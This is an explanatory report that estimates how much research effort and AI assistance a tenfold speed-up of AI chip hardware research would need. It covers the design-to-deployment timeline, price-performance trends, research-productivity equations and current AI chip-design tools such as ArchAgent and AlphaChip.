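# Speeding up hardware research tenfold: what it would take and what limits it

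## What does it mean to speed up hardware research tenfold?

Hardware research is all the research and development that makes computer chips better or cheaper. It includes chip design, manufacturing processes, and the machines and materials that factories use. Private companies in a handful of countries do most of this work.

Some forecasts of AI progress and economic growth assume that AI will take over much of hardware research and make it far faster. This assumption relies on a feedback loop in which better chips run more AI systems, and more capable ones, which could then do more chip research. A weak form of the loop is already familiar, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip design tools. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026)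 include feedback between different fields of research in a model of economic growth. How much the loop could matter depends on how much chip research can speed up, and tenfold is a common figure to test. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse applied the same figure to all technology in 2025, when they wrote about a century of progress in a decade.

### One chip, from idea to data centre

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Rubin, a graphics processor (GPU) from the American company Nvidia, is a good example because the dates of its last stages are public. It reached its first paying customers in 2026.

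Chip design starts with requirements for how much arithmetic the chip should do each second, how quickly it should reach its memory and how much power it may draw. Engineers turn these into an abstract model of the chip's logic, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the model into a physical layout, the plan of the circuit. Along the way they simulate the design, scan its code for errors and prove mathematically that parts of the logic are correct. Each design is for one process node, a generation of fabrication technology such as "2 nanometre", and the factory supplies a design kit with the information engineers need about its process. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate, from conversations with people who know the work, that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Google's early AI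 chips, its tensor processing units (TPUs), provide a rough check. The second generation went into use 27 months after the first, and the next two followed at intervals of 15 months, though the design work on successive generations may have overlapped.

Tape-out is when the finished design is sent for manufacture. Rubin had reached it by August 2025, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025), which relays a Taiwanese newspaper report. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the platform's chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and this one belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Design work continues after tape-out. According to the same newspaper report, trial production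 would start in October 2025 and the final design would follow by March 2026.

Before the fab can start, specialised machines write the layout onto a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab then builds the chip in layers on a wafer 30 centimetres across. It deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask and etches away the parts the pattern leaves open. It implants other elements to change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface flat and goes on to the next layer. The transistors come first, then the metal wiring that connects them. The sequence takes hundreds of steps, any of which can introduce a defect, so the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) has a large effect on cost.

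The finished wafer usually goes to another plant, which saws it into separate chips, tests them and packages the good ones. For an AI chip, packaging also means joining the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls this memory the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The packaged chips go through another round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build them into racks.

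Customers also want to check the product. Nvidia sent them Rubin samples in the first half of 2026, and they had to qualify and validate the platform before preparing to install it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* explains. At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform was moving into full production, with suppliers in more than 350 factories. The first racks to bring in revenue shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and by November they were running in Google, Microsoft and Oracle data centres.

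So about a year passed between tape-out and first sale. Design takes another year or more, so an idea that enters a chip at the start of its design takes at least two years to reach a data centre. Kress called Rubin the fastest rollout in Nvidia's history, but she was referring to how quickly sales grew once the racks were ready.

### Four layers of research

Research goes on behind every stage of the production line just described. This research falls into four layers, which differ in which companies do the work and how the results reach the finished product.

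| Layer | What the research improves | Who does it | What must happen before a product benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Architecture, circuits, layout, number formats | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom, Huawei | A new tape-out, often on a process that already exists |
| Fabrication process | Transistors, wiring, yield, packaging | TSMC and Samsung; for memory also SK Hynix and Micron | The fab adopts the new process, and designers draw chips for it |
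| Tools | Machines that print, deposit, etch and inspect | ASML, Applied Materials and other equipment makers | The maker builds and installs the machine, and a fab works it into a process |
| Materials | Wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, gases | Specialised suppliers, often together with fabs | A fab tests the material and works it into a process |

The boundaries are a little untidy. EDA software is a tool, but it is grouped with chip design here because designers use it. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines for EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

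Chip design has the shortest route to market, since a better architecture can go into the next chip without changing the factory. Improvements in the other three layers, process, tools and materials, have to pass through a working fab. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to integrate a new technology into chip factories at "months", and the time to print a stock of new chips at "many months". These estimates are coarse and don't separate the three layers, which are unlikely to be equally quick. A new etching machine or light-sensitive chemical doesn't improve price or performance until a fab has made it part of a process and somebody has designed a chip for that process. An advance in tools or materials therefore normally waits through the delays of the layers above it as well as its own.

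Recent hardware gains came from several layers at once. Epoch AI lists improved architectures, higher transistor density and lower-precision arithmetic as the most important recent advances. Density depends heavily on process, tools and materials, while architecture and precision are mostly matters of design. AI chips used to work with 32-bit numbers and now often use 8 or 4 bits, which leaves little or no room to go lower. Greatly speeding up chip design alone would therefore leave density improving at its old pace and gain little more from lower precision.

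### Price-performance and its recent growth

We can say that hardware research has become ten times faster only if we can measure what it produces. The usual measure is price-performance, the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it this way, using inflation-adjusted dollars and theoretical peak performance. Price-performance does not track the price of a single chip, which has risen steeply. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its 2016 launch, but it does roughly 200 times as much computing, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much.

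Davidson and colleagues put recent growth in price-performance at 37% a year in their model. *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows a higher rate of 49% a year since 2023, which means a doubling every 1.7 years.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* adds up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid for them, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more. Performance means operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long scores the same. A trend line through the twelve quarters from early 2023 to late 2025 gives the new figure of 49%, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

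The record covers only twelve quarters, and progress within it was uneven. Price-performance grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The trend line is sensitive to that timing. Epoch's value for the last quarter is 2.5 times its value for the first, which averages only about 40% growth a year. Longer records show slower growth. In Epoch's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, and the older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.95 years for the top GPUs. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 37% lies between the long-record and short-record rates, just inside Epoch's interval.

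Price-performance is also an imperfect measure of research because prices can change when the technology does not. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips from four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Epoch's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips that year add up to nearly $200 billion. The two totals do not cover exactly the same chips, but most of the gap must be the designers' margin, which pays for their research and includes their profit. A price war could shrink that margin and raise price-performance sharply without any technical progress. Scarcity can raise prices and so lower price-performance. In November 2026 Kress said that rental rates for one Blackwell chip, the B300, had risen by more than 60% since its introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), although the chip had not got worse.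 Epoch's series misses this rise because it uses purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025. Over a decade such price swings matter much less than the technology does, but over a year or two they could hide a sudden acceleration in research or be mistaken for one.

### Three things "ten times faster" can mean

Speeding up hardware research tenfold can mean three things. The first is ten times the research effort, either from ten times as many researchers or from AI systems that do the same amount of work. The second is finishing each project in a tenth of the time. The third is ten times the rate of progress, so that ten years of improvement happen in one.

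A hypothetical company spends 12 months designing each chip and another 12 months getting it from tape-out to customers, and it starts on the next chip when the last one ships. Each generation improves price-performance by a factor of 1.9, equivalent to 37% a year for two years.

Suppose the company now employs ten times as many designers. They try more ideas, but many of the ideas overlap and the best ones were already on the list, so the gain per generation rises from 1.9 to, say, 2.5. A generation still takes two years, so ten times the research effort makes progress only about one and a half times as fast. The exact gain depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also distinguishes inputs from outputs, since doubling inputs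 need not double outputs.

Suppose instead that AI tools cut the design work tenfold, from 12 months to about five weeks, while fabrication, packaging and customer testing still take a year. A generation then takes a little over 13 months instead of 24, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even this assumes that each new design still brings the full 1.9-fold improvement. If part of that improvement used to come from a new process node every two years, a chip that appears after 13 months will often have to use the old node.

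To progress ten times as fast, the company would have to ship a generation with the full gain every 73 days, or five a year. Or it could keep to one chip a year and make each 23 times better than the last.

Companies overlap their projects, so long projects do not by themselves rule out fast progress. A firm with many design teams could release a chip every month even if each chip took two years. But a team that starts before the previous chip has come back from the fab cannot learn from how that chip turned out. Overlap therefore helps much less when each improvement depends on the result of the previous one than when the improvements are independent.

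The third meaning is the one that matters for the feedback loop, because AI systems benefit directly from better chips, not from research effort. A tenfold speed-up in this sense means achieving in one year the price-performance gains that would take ten years at the recent pace. A laboratory result at Nvidia or TSMC counts only once it appears in chips that people can buy.

### Tenfold in numbers

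Percentages mislead here. Ten times 37% is 370%, and growth of 370% would multiply price-performance by 4.7 in a year. Ten years of growth at 37% compound to much more:

1.37¹⁰ ≈ 23

A tenfold speed-up shortens the doubling time of price-performance from 2.2 years to about 80 days, so price-performance multiplies by about 23 in a single year. At the ordinary pace, computing power that costs $30,000 today would cost about $21,900 a year from now. At ten times that pace, it would cost about $1,300.

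The answer depends heavily on which recent pace one starts from, since any difference in the yearly rate compounds ten times over.

| Recent pace | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years of gains | Doubling time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years | 16-fold | 91 days |
| Davidson and colleagues | 37% | 2.2 years | 23-fold | 80 days |
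| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold | 63 days |

Epoch's confidence interval for the years since 2023 corresponds to gains from 22-fold to 159-fold, a wider range than the whole table covers. Much of that width comes from a single jump, the arrival of Blackwell. The 37% rate depends less on that jump, so 23-fold is a reasonable working figure for a tenfold speed-up. If the pace since 2023 lasts, a tenfold speed-up would instead mean a 54-fold gain in one year.

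## How much more research effort would a tenfold speed-up take?

Economists use a standard equation to describe how research effort improves technology. In this equation, the effort needed for a 23-fold gain in one year depends on the returns to research (r) and the parallelization penalty (λ). The chip industry has a long record from which to estimate r, but there is almost no evidence from hardware for estimating λ.

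### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Researchers have since applied versions of it to single technologies, computing hardware among them, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*. For hardware, with ^ meaning "to the power of", it is:

growth rate of H = θ × E^λ × H^(−β)

H is hardware quality, for example price-performance, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it improves in a year. E is research effort. The constant θ depends on the units and cancels out in every comparison below.

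The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If a field doubles its researchers overnight, progress becomes twice as fast when λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast when λ is 0.5, because some of the newcomers repeat each other's work or have to wait for results.

The exponent β describes how much harder research gets as the technology improves. If β is 0.2, each doubling of H reduces the growth that a given effort can produce by 13%. If β were zero, a team of constant size could keep H growing at the same rate forever.

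For growth to stay steady, effort has to rise just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. That happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of H, which gives:

r = λ/β = growth rate of H ÷ growth rate of E

r is the number of times H doubles while effort doubles once. When growth is steady, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is the same whichever we use. We can't tell from a record of steady growth whether λ = 1 and β = 0.2 or λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, because both give an r of 5.

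### Moore's law from 1971 to 2014

The usual estimate for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studies Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor chip doubles about every two years. The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues explains the method.

They collected data on research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, Motorola and Samsung. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned chips. They then divided the total by the average earnings of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They call this the "effective number of researchers", which differs from a headcount because research budgets also pay for equipment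 and materials.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year over the same period (with continuous compounding). Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while effort doubled about four times, which also gives an r of about 5.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. A researcher in 2014 contributed one-eighteenth as much percentage growth as a researcher in 1971, and the chip industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep Moore's law going. But the same data show that chip research has had unusually high returns. The working paper estimates β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, or an r of about 0.3. Doubling research effort has therefore gone with about a third of a doubling in economy-wide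 productivity, compared with five doublings in transistor counts for chips. Most estimates of β for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7.2, also far above the 0.2 for chips.

Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, which took 21 doublings. Research productivity in chips fell so far because it dropped a little with each one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for the extra research effort because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

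Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one improves chips by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. This is a fair objection to the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, and they say themselves that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate in some ways. The objection doesn't affect r, which depends only on how fast transistor counts and research effort grew.

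### The effort calculation

When a speed-up begins, the level of hardware is still the same, so the faster growth has to come from more research effort. For the growth rate to be ten times higher, E^λ has to be ten times higher, so effort E has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ). That is ten times the effort if λ = 1 and 100 times if λ = 0.5.

Effort then has to keep rising, because each gain makes the next one harder. A year at the tenfold pace multiplies price-performance by 23, and with r = 5 the effort needed to hold that pace grows by:

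23^(1/5) ≈ 1.9

| λ | Effort needed at once | Effort needed after one year at the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times today's | 19 times |
| 0.75 | 22 times | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 190 times |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 590 times |

If effort jumped to ten times today's level and stayed there, the first year (with λ = 1) would bring an 11-fold gain instead of a 23-fold one. That is still nearly eight years of progress at the recent pace. Progress would slow further in the second year.

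At the industry's growth rate of 6.8% a year, research effort takes 34 years to rise tenfold, and the further factor of 1.9 takes another nine. Human researchers could not supply such an increase, so the forecasts rely on AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Once AI systems are as capable as human researchers, a little over a year of such growth would allow 18 times as many of them to run. The increase at constant cost would be somewhat smaller, because part of the growth comes from extra spending. At the same rate, a 100-fold increase would take two years and a 316-fold increase two and a half.

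If that growth rate held, even a low λ would delay the speed-up by only a year or two. But that rate is for artificial researchers alone, while research effort in Bloom and colleagues' data also includes test wafers, machines and materials. An r of 5 describes what happened when researchers and these other inputs grew together. Later sections examine what happens when only the amount of thinking grows.

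### More researchers or faster ones

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) explains the parallelization penalty by comparing research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by making everything twice. But a research field that doubles its researchers gains almost nothing if both halves make the same discovery, because a second copy of a blueprint is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only if the field can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

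The research equation accounts for some of this waste through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could achieve any pace of progress, even with λ = 0.4. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

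He therefore adds a ceiling to his model. Useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities, the effort available and the amount that current tools and organisation can put to use at once. He calls the second quantity parallelization technology. Better tools raise the ceiling, but someone has to invent them first. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time.

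The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the standard equation still works. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology itself, progress can still accelerate without end, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automated research may grow faster than human research did but not keep accelerating. Even then, a lasting tenfold speed-up is possible if the one-off jump is big enough.

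The article doesn't estimate where the ceiling lies, for chips or anything else, and Trammell writes that the question "has barely been studied". He thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can infer little about a sudden tenfold or hundredfold jump in effort from the record of Moore's law, in which effort grew by 6.8% a year.

Faster researchers avoid much of the problem. If researchers worked and experiments ran ten times as fast, a field would do ten years of work in one year with the same number of people, whatever the value of λ. A field could also combine greater speed with more researchers. With λ = 0.4, a field that did everything five times as fast would need about six times as many researchers to gain the remaining factor of two, compared with 316 times as many if it only added researchers.

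AI can speed up thinking in this way, but some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of training an AI model. More computing power allows more training runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes something like faster chips. A process experiment in a fab also has steps that must happen in order, so faster thinking alone can't shorten it.

AI researchers also differ from human ones in ways that could raise or lower λ. New copies can start with everything the others know and share complete records of their experiments, which should make them easier to coordinate. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied.

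### The evidence on λ

Erdil and colleagues obtained a reasonably precise estimate of λ in only one case, the chess engine Stockfish. They measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day, and progress by how much less computing the engine needed to play equally well. Their best fit was λ = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. If chip research had the same λ, a tenfold speed-up would take about 360 times the effort at once. The figure would be about 130 times if λ were one standard error higher, and 1,600 times if it were one lower. The estimate may also be biased, since developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas.

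Their other estimates are much less certain. For the productivity of the American economy, they found λ = 1.33, with a standard error above 0.8. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 years of data gave about as much information on λ as three independent observations. For four areas of software, including computer vision and linear programming, their central estimates range from 1.3 to 2.1. Each rests on a single data point and on assumptions they chose beforehand, and the 90% intervals run from about 0.2 to 11.

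Older studies mostly give lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85, of how strongly the output of ideas responds to research inputs. Many of them use patents to measure research. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of filings without any change in the research behind them, which can make estimates of λ far too low. At 0.2, a tenfold speed-up would take 100,000 times the effort, so we can conclude little from the calculation without a better estimate of λ.

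None of these estimates comes from chips, and the data on Moore's law can't provide one because Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a constant rate. They set λ to 1, arguing partly that wages already reflect differences in talent. Companies that hire weaker researchers as they expand pay them less, so measured effort rises by less. As a check, they also try λ = 0.75, which lowers the yearly fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1% but leaves r at 5.

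They also write that duplication and a shortage of talent could well appear if a field tried to double its research within a year, but should be milder when research expands gradually. This matters more for a sudden speed-up than for their own study. A tenfold speed-up would need research to expand by much more than a doubling, so a λ well below 1 seems the safer assumption. The growth model GATE, which a later section covers, uses a low value.

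### How reliable is an r of 5?

Much depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the table converts each into a value of r.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r | Yearly rise in effort at the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of each company's research that matches its chip patents | 8-fold | 7.3 | 1.5 times |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips | 11-fold | 6.3 | 1.7 times |
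| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5 | 1.9 times |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips | 26-fold | 4.6 | 2.0 times |
| Intel alone, chip patents only | 347-fold | 2.6 | 3.3 times |

The Intel row mostly reflects the growth of one young company, which did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other rows give an r between 4.6 and 7.3. That range probably understates the uncertainty, because Bloom and colleagues cut their main estimate of the rise in effort by a factor of four within a year. Their January 2017 draft put the rise at more than 75-fold, which implies an r of only 3.5.

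Converting spending into numbers of researchers adds another error. If chip engineers' pay rose faster than that of other graduates, the real increase in effort was smaller than 18-fold and r was higher. Erdil and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction for anyone planning a surge, because doubling the budget of a field that already spends heavily may buy less than double the research. Adjusting for wages may not fully correct for this.

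The measure of output also differs from the one used here. Transistor counts miss gains from better architecture and lower-precision arithmetic, and they rise when a company makes a bigger chip. If we use price-performance instead and assume that research effort has kept growing at 6.8% a year, Epoch AI's data since the early 2010s imply an r of about 4, and the faster growth since 2023 implies nearly 6. An r of 5 falls in the middle of that range, but this is only a rough check because it combines recent output with effort data that end in 2014.

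Dividing one growth rate by the other can give a very inaccurate r, however. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues got an r of 2.4 this way and only 0.83 from a full statistical fit. The shortcut works best when output and effort both grow steadily, and chips fit that condition better than Stockfish, whose strength jumped in 2020. Even so, an error as large as the one for Stockfish would bring r for chips below 2, and effort would then have to rise more than sixfold for each year at the tenfold pace.

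More basically, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, from data on the American economy, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They say a similar criticism applies to the other cases that Bloom and colleagues studied. It is hard to believe that chips would have improved without chip research, but some of the improvement may have come from work outside the 41 companies, such as in optics or chemistry. If so, a surge in chip research alone would achieve less than r = 5 implies.

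Finally, r is an average over 43 years and may have been lower in the later ones. Bloom and colleagues mention talk of Moore's law slowing down but keep the growth rate at 35% throughout. They argue that a slowdown would strengthen their conclusion that research productivity is falling. It would also mean a lower r for the most recent years, which are the best guide to what comes next. Recent gains in price-performance have also depended partly on lower-precision arithmetic, and precision can't be reduced much further.

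A tenfold speed-up would bring as much improvement in less than five years as there was from 1971 to 2014, at a time when transistors are much closer to their physical limits. With λ = 1, research effort after five years would have to be 230 times today's if r = 5, or about 5,300 times if r = 2.5.

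## How much faster can AI make chip design?

Nearly all chip design work before tape-out is done on computers. An AI system can propose a circuit, test it in simulation and try again without waiting for a fab, so design is the part of hardware research where AI can help soonest. AI has already cut some design tasks from months to hours, but there is no public evidence of a similar gain on a complete commercial chip.

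### From specification to first silicon

A design goes through seven steps. In practice they overlap, and engineers often have to return to an earlier one.

| Step | What engineers do | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Choose the chip's functions, architecture, speed and power | Simulating many possible architectures |
| Logic description | Write code, called RTL, for what each part does in each clock cycle | Turning loose descriptions into exact ones |
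| Verification | Test the code against the specification | Slow simulations, and tracing each failure to its cause |
| Layout | Use EDA tools to turn the code into logic gates, place them and connect them | Tool runs that last from hours to weeks |
| Final checks | Confirm timing, power use and the fab's drawing rules | Late changes that undo earlier work |
| Tape-out | Send the layout off so that mask-making can begin | The high price of a mistake |
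| Testing first silicon | Start up the first finished chips and run real software on them | Waiting for the chips, and for new ones if they have a serious fault |

People working on custom chips reported that verification takes 49% of project time on average, according to the 2026 edition of a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells design software, and Wilson Research Group, published on Siemens's Verification Academy site. According to SemiWiki, respondents to an earlier edition put debugging at 47% of verification time, which would make it almost a quarter of the whole project. Designers also spent about half their own time on verification, and processor projects had around five verification engineers for every designer.

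Simulation is slow because ordinary computers have to imitate billions of transistors. Specialised equipment helps, and in April Siemens (2026) announced that it and Nvidia had used such equipment to capture trillions of clock cycles of an unbuilt design within days. But a real chip running at 2 gigahertz completes a trillion cycles in about eight minutes, so a few trillion cover well under an hour of operation.

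Most chips still aren't ready for production the first time they are made. Only 5% of custom-chip respondents to Siemens EDA's 2026 survey reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version back from the fab could go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, and Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* puts it at 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020. Siemens EDA changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises caution in comparing exact values from before and after the change. The fall from 2024 to 2026 is easier to trust because both surveys used the new method. The 2026 figure comes from a sample of 320 people, many of them working on processors and AI accelerators, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

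Most projects also run late. Harry Foster, who leads the study, told Semiconductor Engineering in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the share behind schedule was about two-thirds for many years and rose to 75% in the 2024 survey. Siemens EDA's summary for 2026 gives no percentage, only "most".

Foster warns against blaming any single cause for the fall in first-silicon success. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he notes that chips now contain more processors and more embedded software, and have to meet more safety and security requirements. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that a product can fail when its hardware and software run together under real conditions, even if every block has passed its own tests. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports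 that the decline in the 2024 data was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including operators of large data centres.

### Two tasks with a human baseline

Nvidia reports the largest speed-up. Chip layouts are built from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, and each new process node needs its own library of them. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that porting a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight engineers about ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. An AI system that learns by trial and error now does it overnight on one GPU.

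Both figures come from Nvidia and leave out the work of building the system, but a drop from ten months to one night is far too large to result only from how Nvidia counted the work. The effect on a whole project is much smaller. Eight engineers for ten months is 80 months of labour, about 2% of the total if 200 engineers work on a chip for a year and a half. The saving also comes only once per process node, because later chips on the same node can reuse the library. Dally called verification "the really long pole" and said Nvidia was still a long way from having AI design chips without human input.

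Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used ArchAgent at an earlier step, the choice of architecture, to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and its replacement policy decides which data to discard when the cache is full. Language models write policies as computer code, and a simulator measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle with each one. The best policies become the starting point for the next round.

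On recorded workloads from Google's data centres, ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that ran 8.2% faster than a simple standard one. The previous best policy was 2.9% faster than the standard one. On SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that researchers have studied for years, ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain another 0.9%. ArchAgent was three to five times as fast as the inventors of earlier policies, based on their own estimates of how long their work had taken.

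The two results differ because people had already found most of the gains on SPEC. On the Google workloads, the policy that held the SPEC record was 9.5% slower than the simple standard policy, so there was still plenty of room for improvement. AI design tools face the same diminishing returns as human researchers, and the 18-day result is the better guide to a field that thousands of engineers have already tried to improve.

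Simulation time also limited ArchAgent. A full test of one policy could take more than 12 hours for one processor core and two to four days for several. Gupta and colleagues therefore searched with shorter tests and kept the full ones for the final candidates. They also had to check by hand that engineers could build the winning policies in hardware. One early policy seemed to beat the record by 3 to 4%, but only because a flaw in the simulator dropped some data instead of writing it to memory.

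A second version, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), worked on prefetching, which means fetching data before the processor needs it. It searched for up to two months and beat the human winner of a 2026 prefetching competition by 0.3%. Nearly all of the gain came with a single core. With several cores, simulation was too slow for the search to get far.

### The AlphaChip dispute

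AlphaChip works on the layout step. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, published in *Nature* in June 2021. The system places a chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory, one by one on a grid. A simpler method then fills in the small cells, and the layout is scored on estimated wire length and crowding. AlphaChip trains on earlier designs before it starts on a new one.

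The 2021 paper claimed that in under six hours the system could produce a layout that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. The experts needed months. The six hours did not include the time the system spent training on earlier designs. Google used the method for its next TPU.

Other researchers had trouble confirming the result. A second group at Google, led by Satrajit Chatterjee, found in 2022 that older methods did as well or better on public test circuits, but Google declined to publish their paper. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of the code Google had released and tested it. Their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* reports that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better than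 Google's method. They also found that the code used starting positions from another company's layout tool, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* in 2021.

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, brought these findings together in *The False Dawn* (2023) and in a later article for *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that the 2021 paper had never supported its main claim. Google kept the test designs secret, and the paper left out steps needed to repeat the work and gave too little detail about the human designers it used for comparison.

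Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had skipped the practice stage, used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on older process nodes. They added that the method works without the starting positions, and pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The complaint about the practice stage is serious, because learning from earlier designs was the main idea of the method. But outsiders could not reproduce Google's practice stage, because it used the company's own unpublished designs.

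*Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum in September 2024 with more detail on the method. Google released a version of AlphaChip with the practice stage already done. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip has produced "superhuman" layouts for three generations of TPUs. There is little reason to doubt that Google uses it. Showing that it beats the best alternative tools would require a test on designs that both sides can see, and the two sides still disagree about which tests are fair. Even if the 2021 claim is right, AlphaChip speeds up only part of the layout step.

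Markov told Tom's Hardware that some of the biggest gains from AI in chip design come from dull work. For example, he said that turning a written description of a chip's power wiring into a formal one used to take a couple of days and now takes a couple of hours.

### Agents that design whole processors

An AI agent carries out a long series of steps using software tools, with little human help. Verkor, a start-up, has used agents for the whole process of chip design, from specification to layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that Verkor's agent was given a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor core and a trusted simulator to check against, and produced a finished layout in 12 hours. The paper compares the core's speed to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron.

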